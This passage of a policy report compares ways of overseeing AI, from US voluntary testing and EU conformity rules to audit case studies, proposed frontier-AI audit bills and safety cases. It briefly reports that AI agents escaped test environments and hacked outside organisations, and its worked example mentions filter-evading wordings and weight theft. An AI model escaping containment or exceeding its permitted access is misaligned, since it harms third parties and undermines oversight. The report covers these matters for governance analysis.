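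Voluntary arrangements can also give testers better access. OpenAI let AISI see the workings of its safeguards, knowing that AISI could not use the findings to fine it or block its product. A company facing a regulator might hand over only what the law required. But this advantage depends on keeping testing separate from punishment, and the Commerce Department both houses CAISI and issued the order against Anthropic. Compulsory testing can also provide good access, as it does for the FDA, which obtains detailed trial data by law, including data on failures.

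Some secrecy is also necessary, because published cyber benchmarks could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. This justifies keeping the test questions secret, but not the deadlines, the grounds for a decision or the means of challenging one. Drug regulators, for example, publish their standards and still protect trade secrets.

The lack of such rules is the present system's most serious weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It also finds no published criteria for trusted partners. The NSA has its own interests, because it both breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, and a model that finds software flaws is useful for both.

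The federation proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluation standards, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing partners. Both changes would fit within the voluntary system. They would take time and money, but the centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for funding.

Secret criteria also make it easier for officials to favour one company over another, and a company that does not know the rule cannot show that it was treated unequally. The administration was already in conflict with Anthropic before the June order. In February, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop restrictions on using its technology for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. This does not prove that the order was politically motivated, and the delay to GPT-5.6 shows that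 Anthropic was not the only company affected.

A law would not remove the need for emergency powers. Mowshowitz, a strong critic of the June order, still thinks the White House must be able to have a model like Fable taken offline and should get some deference in an emergency. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that Amodei called for compulsory testing by a qualified third party two days before the order. Anthropic might benefit from rules that also bind its competitors, but its position makes it harder to argue that developers would accept only voluntary tests.

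The case for binding rules is therefore strongest for decisions to delay or withdraw a model. Voluntary testing has worked well for finding and fixing faults, and a law could leave much of that cooperation in place. In June, however, the government used something close to a veto without the published standard, reasons and right of appeal that normally come with one.

Congress has considered more modest changes. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law and raise its authorised funding to $20 million, and a broader draft bill would authorise $100 million. Transformer notes that a legal mandate would make it harder for a hostile administration to push CAISI aside. More money would let CAISI test more models, but would not by itself require developers or the White House to act on the results.

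## Conformity to technical standards

When US officials restricted AI models in June 2026, they had no published standard to apply. European Union (EU) product law sets public requirements, and officials do not examine most products before sale. Instead, the maker checks the product against the requirements and takes legal responsibility for the result. The EU uses this method for toys, lifts and medical devices, and has extended it to AI.

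### The European method

The EU adopted the method in 1985, after governments had spent years trying to agree on technical details in legislation. A toy for small children shows how it works:

1. **The law states essential requirements.** Toys for children under three must not have parts small enough to swallow or inhale.
2. **Standards bodies write the detail.** The European Commission asks private organisations called CEN, CENELEC and ETSI to draft a standard. The toy standard describes a small test cylinder, and no loose part may fit entirely inside it.
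3. **The Commission reviews the standard.** If it is satisfied, it lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a *harmonised standard*.
4. **The maker tests the product** and keeps a technical file.
5. **A *notified body* examines riskier products.** This is an outside organisation, often a private firm, that a national authority has judged competent.
6. **The maker signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark.** The mark is the maker's own statement, not an official approval.
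7. **Authorities check the market.** They can test samples, demand the technical file and order a recall.

Companies do not have to follow a harmonised standard, but the law presumes that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that the product does not conform. A company that uses another method must show that the method is good enough.

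### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants with the CE mark. European law required a notified body to assess them, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland had to review the design documents, audit PIP's quality system and visit periodically to check that the company followed it. The law allowed unannounced visits and product tests but did not clearly require them.

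PIP's documents described an approved medical silicone, but for years the company filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone, and staff hid the evidence before inspections. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested.

French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A British expert review in 2012 confirmed that the implants ruptured more often than other brands, but did not find that the gel was toxic. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

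Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They did have to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left compensation to national law, and Schmitt lost her case in Germany. In 2021, however, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

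The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in 2021, closed the gaps that PIP had exploited. Notified bodies must now visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples. For the riskiest devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the amount of material a manufacturer buys matches the number of devices it makes. These checks are much harder to cheat on than an audit of documents. The regulation also set stricter conditions for notified bodies, which contributed to a shortage of them. The EU had to extend its deadlines for older devices to as late as 2028.

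### High-risk AI systems

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies the CE method to "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. Others are stand-alone systems used in sensitive fields, including employment, education, migration and biometrics (identifying or classifying people by physical features such as their faces).

The makers of both kinds must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. They must also meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

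Most makers of stand-alone AI systems assess their own systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, notes that biometric systems are currently the only stand-alone systems for which the Act can require assessment by a notified body. Makers of biometric systems can often avoid this outside assessment by applying harmonised standards in full. For AI inside a product, the law on that product determines who does the assessment, and adding AI does not by itself make an outside assessment compulsory.

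### A hiring tool, from classification to market

Suppose a company wants to sell software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Once the high-risk rules apply, it will have to go through these steps:

1. **Classification.** The AI Act lists tools for selecting job applicants as high-risk. There is an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, such as one that only converts CVs to a common format, although the maker must document its reasoning and register the system. The ranking tool does not qualify, because it profiles people.
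2. **Risk management.** The company works out how the tool could do harm, for example by marking down people who took time off to raise children, and reduces those risks.
3. **Data.** It examines the training data for bias. It may use sensitive information such as ethnicity if this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but must delete it afterwards.
4. **Design and documentation.** The tool keeps logs, and the company writes instructions and makes sure that a recruiter can understand and overrule the ranking.
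5. **Self-assessment.** The company checks the tool and its own quality management system against the requirements. No notified body takes part.
6. **Declaration.** It signs the declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database.
7. **Sale and use.** An employer that buys the tool must assign a competent person to oversee it and tell applicants that it is in use. The company monitors the tool's performance and repeats the assessment after any substantial change.

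National authorities would normally supervise this company. If it had also developed the general-purpose model behind the tool, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, would do so instead.

None of these steps is compulsory before 2 December 2027. A tool on the market by then can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch early. Some other rules already apply. Data protection and discrimination law cover hiring software, the AI Act bans most systems that infer emotions in the workplace, and a chatbot that interviews applicants must tell them it is not human.

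### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model gets no CE mark under the AI Act because it has no single use against which its maker could declare conformity. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), all developers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission, evaluate the models, and assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of human control.

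Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in August 2025. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety and security chapter write a framework for managing severe risks and a report on each model, and send both to the AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

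Unlike following a harmonised standard, following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity. The Code also leaves a central decision to each developer, which sets and justifies its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable.

### What applies in December 2026

The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems and added new prohibitions. The dates below come from the amending regulation and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

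| Duty | Original date | Date after the amendments | Applies in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation, unfair social scoring and similar practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later | Unchanged | Yes |
| Disclosing chatbots and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Yes |
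| Ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | No |

The high-risk rules were delayed mainly because the standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities they needed. In May 2023, the Commission requested the standards by 30 April 2025 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025), but CEN and CENELEC missed this initial deadline. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure to save time. If the consultation on a draft went well, the standard could skip the final vote, and any comments would be held for the next version.

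CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (July 2026) announced the first standard written to support the EU AI Act. The standard covers quality management, one of ten areas in the Commission's request for standards. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. The risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was still a draft for consultation in May.

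### Enforcement so far

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, examine them, and order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains that the office prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers where discussion is not enough.

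The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. In another set, the office asked developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring.

The most serious case concerns AI agents, models that take actions on computers. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments during the summer and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

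The Act exempts some research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers these incidents, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission adopts that view and the courts accept it, the Act will apply to some dangers that arise before release.

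The AI Office may struggle to investigate many cases like this. Shortly before enforcement began, only 40 of its 140 staff were working on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

### When experts do not agree on good practice

A standard records what experts regard as good practice. For toys, decades of choking accidents have shown which parts are dangerous, and testers can measure those parts with a cylinder. There is far less experience of this kind with AI, and some disagreements about good practice are about values, which more data cannot settle.

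Definitions of fairness for the hiring tool can conflict. In an invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women meet its requirements. A tool that selects exactly those people accepts 40% of the men and 20% of the women. To accept 30% of each group instead, it would have to reject 10 qualified men and accept 10 unqualified women. The requirements themselves might also reflect past discrimination. A standard can set one definition of fairness, which is a political decision, or require the company to choose and document its own. In the second case, two tools that treat applicants very differently could both conform.

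Another problem with standards for frontier models is that the tests are unreliable. Brundage and colleagues describe even the standards for how developers should work with outside assessors as "nascent", and warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

Supporters argue that standards let the law keep pace with technology, because parliament can set lasting aims and engineers can update the methods without a new vote. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes standards as voluntary but "decisive for legal certainty", because they help companies know what to do and authorities know what to check. Small companies benefit especially, since they may not be able to afford lawyers to interpret a phrase such as "appropriate human oversight".

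The record on AI does not yet support the claim about speed. The first standard came more than three years after the Commission requested it, and legislators had to postpone their own rules while they waited for the others. Supporters can fairly reply that the request came before the Act was final and that revising a standard should be quicker than writing one. But a revision will be quick only if the experts agree on what to change.

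Critics object that the method hands political choices to committees where industry has the most influence. Taking part requires years of unpaid meetings, which a large company can afford more easily than a charity. The European Ombudsman has questioned the Commission about the transparency and inclusiveness of the process for AI. The Commission does review each standard before giving it legal effect, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) notes that experts from ANEC, a consumer organisation, contributed from the beginning. These safeguards give consumers a voice but do not make the committees accountable to voters. The objection is strong for questions such as how much bias to accept, which legislators could decide themselves, but weak for technical details such as the format of a log file.

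Another criticism is that conformity assessment certifies paperwork. The first AI standard covers how a company manages its work, not how well a particular system performs, and PIP also had a certified quality system. Good management makes a company more likely to find and fix faults, and the Act has separate requirements for the system itself. But most makers of stand-alone systems will assess their own compliance with those requirements, so the reliability of the process depends largely on whether authorities test products as well as read files. For a hiring tool, an authority could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the rankings.

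## Independent audit and delegated certification

Self-assessment depends on the maker being honest and careful, so laws and customers often require an outside check. These checks can also fail, as when TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that assessed PIP's breast implants, missed the manufacturer's fraud for years.

An audit is informative only if five things are in place:

- The auditor needs a standard to compare the company with. Otherwise two auditors can draw opposite conclusions from the same facts.
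- The auditor needs access to private information. Otherwise the auditor sees only what the company chooses to show, as happened at PIP.
- The auditor must be competent, because someone who does not understand the technology has to accept the company's explanations.
- The auditor must be independent. If the company can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, auditors have a reason to be lenient.
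- Bad findings must have consequences, or the company has little reason to fix anything.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the state pollution board. The board could strip a dishonest auditor of its certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

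Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 plants under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four features:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
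2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors had reported readings just under the limit for 73% of plants, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the result cannot be explained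 by better firms joining the scheme.

The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the board kept its harshest penalties for them. As a result, the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. A few very dirty plants under the old system also affect the average, and limiting their influence reduces the estimated fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

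Duflo and her co-authors tested the four features as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay had its own effect. They caution that the results may not hold in other industries.

The finding about incentives probably transfers to AI, since an auditor of a frontier developer would also want to be hired again, but the method of checking transfers less well. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later and compare the reading with a legal limit. There is no such number for judging whether a company's safeguards are adequate, and the model may have changed by the time the second team arrives. Random assignment also needs a pool of capable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but few organisations can examine a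 frontier model. Honest reports also had consequences in Gujarat because the board could close a factory or cut off its electricity.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In *delegated certification*, a regulator lets private staff make official findings on its behalf. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies heavily on this practice. Selected Boeing employees check parts of a new aircraft against the rules and approve them for the FAA, while Boeing pays their salaries. In 2019 the agency's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the delegated work itself.

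The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To push the nose back down, Boeing added flight control software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 a faulty reading made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air flight until it crashed off Indonesia. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

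The FAA never properly reviewed MCAS as a whole. In 2016 Boeing changed the software to let it move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* (2020) that FAA flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training said they did not. By November 2016 the agency had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

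*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House transportation committee, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the agency.

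The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Among the respondents who judged Boeing's work on the regulator's behalf, 39% had perceived undue pressure from the company and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey does not prove that this pressure caused the errors over MCAS.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the employees whom a manufacturer selects for delegated certification work, and managers who interfere with them face fines. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their systems. The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates findings on critical design features. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the act reported that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation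 against the employees who do this work.

The FAA was already relying on delegation before 2017, and flying had become very safe during that time. But a regulator that delegates still needs enough expertise to decide which judgements to make itself and to notice when a delegated judgement is wrong. A government that licensed private AI verifiers would need enough expertise to do the same.

### Inspecting the auditors after Enron

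The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts from its investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company, so it could have lost a valuable client by auditing strictly.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit body that registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine or bar them. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. As Duflo and colleagues recount, three former heads of the commission supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

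The board's inspectors read the auditor's working papers to check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In 2024 they found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. The company accounts in those audits may still have been correct, and the inspectors deliberately picked many of the riskier audits. But without inspections, investors would not have known about these weaknesses.

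Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in America. Auditors in countries that let the board inspect them were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls, which suggests better work. The countries may differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with the evidence from Gujarat.

Auditors can also cheat when their own work is inspected. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million after senior staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and the firm revised some of its audit papers. The Gujarat auditors knew that someone might repeat their measurements, but they didn't know which ones.

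### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The auditor compares the rates at which the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 20% of women, for example, the ratio for women is 0.5. The summary must include this ratio, but the law does not set a minimum.

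For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions and lets each employer judge whether its own tool does so. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law. An employer with an unfavourable audit result may also prefer to decide that the law does not apply.

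In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The auditors also made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, and 75% did not reach the right department.

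Applicants rarely know how a tool ranked them, so a system that relies on their complaints will miss most violations. A public register of every employer that uses such a tool, including those claiming an exemption, would at least give inspectors a list of employers to check.

### Assurance levels for frontier AI

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how much confidence it deserves. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, decision-making and internal use of models.

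| Level | What the auditor works from | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information that the company provides | Mainly whether claims about a particular system hold up, within a limited period | The best of current practice; proposed as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on company statements | Broader findings about risks across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
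| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions and wider checks of systems and processes | Findings about the company that depend much less on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification designed to withstand deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The levels should discourage a company from presenting a brief check of one product as proof that the whole organisation is safe. An AAL-2 auditor can find mistakes and inconsistencies, but no audit can yet rule out a determined fraud like PIP's. To rule out a hidden model, for instance, an auditor would have to account for how the company used its computing power. Brundage and colleagues call for research and early trials to make the two highest levels practical.

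### Three legal routes

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* identifies the audit requirement as the main difference from similar laws in New York and California. California's SB 53 relies on published safety frameworks.

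U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill was referred to two House committees the same day. The terms below come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Monetary amounts are counted over 36 months, and each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it.

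| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with it |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

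Under the bill, the annual auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, and the verifier judges whether that framework is good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, likes this design because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute.

A verifier's review would work as follows:

1. The Commerce Department licenses the verifier after examining its methods, staff and independence from the AI industry.
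2. The developer hires the verifier and gives it access to unredacted records, systems and staff.
3. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the department and the developer at the same time.
4. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems. The verifier then has seven days to say whether the plan is adequate.
5. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it.
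6. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

Sending the report to both sides at once makes it harder for a developer to hide or soften a bad finding. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

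The standard verifiers would apply is vague. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether faster drug research outweighs a small chance of a pandemic. That question is also partly political, and under the bill a private firm would answer it first.

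The July text would also stop states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers, and the sponsors' summary names Illinois's SB 315 among its targets. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's revised outline, released on 19 November, would instead let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the revision includes audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. By late November, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan had not released the full text. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

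Anthropic has circulated a competing draft. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, review each developer and its models regularly, and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

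Evaluators would need no licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). This would let more organisations start sooner but give the government less control over their quality. Requiring a judge's approval protects a company from an arbitrary order like the one that took Anthropic's models offline in June. It could also delay action in a real emergency, when the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act first and defend the decision afterwards.

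### Whether AI auditing can work

The first practical obstacle is a shortage of auditors. Brundage and colleagues want the number to grow rapidly without a loss of quality, but those aims conflict. Strict independence rules exclude some of the most competent candidates for having worked for developers. Waiting periods for people who move between the industry and auditing would reduce the conflict of interest but would also lose some expertise. The FRONTIER Act would let verifiers subcontract specialised work, which should help. But very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the department had licensed one with room for a client, so the requirement would never take effect if no organisation qualified.

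The sponsors argue that private verifiers can keep up with the technology. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), written for an earlier draft, calls them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". They can probably hire faster and pay more than a government agency. However, they also need customers, a weakness that the Gujarat and Enron cases exposed.

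The FRONTIER Act bars payment that depends on the result of the annual audit, and neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. These rules would not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor the following year. Paying auditors from a central fund, and having someone other than the developer choose them, would address this problem more directly. The bill already provides for the department to collect fees from large developers to run a register, so Congress could extend that system to pay for audits. Because there are so few auditors, whoever chooses them would have to consider their skills instead of choosing entirely at random.

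The department could also order a fresh assessment to check a verifier's findings, much as the engineering colleges repeated measurements in Gujarat. It would not have to recheck a fixed share of reports, but verifiers would take the threat of a recheck more seriously if it did. Brundage and colleagues would go further and create a body like the accounting board. The government would approve its standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

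Under the bill, licensed verifiers would face little risk of being sued. Someone harmed in a catastrophe could sue a verifier only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, one disaster could bankrupt a verifier, and insurers might refuse to cover the work. But such broad immunity would also protect careless verifiers, which makes the department's power to revoke licences more important.

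Confidentiality is a harder problem than in accounting, because a leak could help someone steal a model or get around its safeguards. The bill lets developers require annual auditors to work on their premises and limit what the auditors copy or write down. This is reasonable for model weights, but if the same limits applied to ordinary evidence, an inspector could not check how the auditor had reached a conclusion. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that the bill also needs to require records made at the time of the events, because otherwise oversight begins too late. Without such records, an auditor who arrives a year after a decision to release a model would have to rely on people's memories.

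Like licensing, compulsory audits can favour established companies. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors respond to this concern by covering only companies that spend heavily on AI. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, says this spares smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape". A company that has spent $1 billion developing AI can afford an annual audit, so the objection to the law itself is weak. It becomes stronger if large customers and insurers demand audits from every supplier, as Brundage and colleagues hope government buyers will do for frontier AI.

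The thresholds also create a safety problem because the department could raise them but not lower them. Only Congress could extend the law to a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

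## Safety cases and review inside AI companies

Between visits from outside auditors, an AI company's own staff decide whether to start a training run, let colleagues use a new model or switch off an existing one. OpenAI now wants to base such decisions on safety cases, which developed in nuclear power and spread to offshore oil.

### Claim, argument and evidence

The *evidence* in a safety case includes test results, calculations and operating records. The *argument* is a series of smaller claims that show why the evidence supports the overall *claim* of safety. A folder of test results without an argument is not a safety case, because nobody can tell which results matter or what follows if one of them is wrong.

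Britain began licensing commercial nuclear sites after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, and operators came to justify the safety of their plants to inspectors in writing. The method spread to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, workers on this North Sea platform started a pump without knowing that another shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded, and 167 men died.

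Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that the system for handing over unfinished maintenance had failed and that government inspections had been superficial. He recommended that each operator write a safety case covering its management as well as its equipment. Regulations made in 1992 prohibited anyone from running an offshore installation in British waters unless the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, had accepted its safety case.

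### A worked example for an AI model

Suppose a company wants to offer a model through a service. It claims that the model gives a novice no meaningful help in breaking into a small firm's well-maintained network. It defines a novice as someone who can program a little but has never hacked anything, and meaningful help as help that raises the chance of success by more than two percentage points. The numbers here are invented.

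| Smaller claim | Evidence | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model adds little even without safeguards | 150 novices each spend a week attacking a replica network with an unrestricted version, and none gets in | Real attackers may have months, or the testers may not have brought out the model's full ability |
| Filters block requests for help with an attack | The filters stop 99% of test requests | Someone finds a wording that works and shares it |
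| Staff catch people who keep trying | They detect 90% of test attackers | Banned attackers open new accounts |
| The weights stay secure | Hired hackers fail to steal them | A more skilled thief succeeds and removes the safeguards |

The rule of three puts the upper bound on the success rate at 2% when there are no successes in 150 attempts, so the trial only just supports the claim. A critic could accept this result and still reject the definition of "meaningful", because a 2% success rate would mean 200 break-ins if 10,000 novices tried.

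The argument can also fail when the smaller claims are combined. If the filters miss 1% of attacks and staff miss 10%, only 0.1% should get past both, provided the failures are independent. But an attack disguised as ordinary programming may fool both the filters and the staff. In the worst case, the staff miss every attack that the filters miss, and 1% get past both.

The claim covers only novices. The company would need a separate safety case for experienced hackers, who might gain much more from the same model.

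### The Nimrod Review

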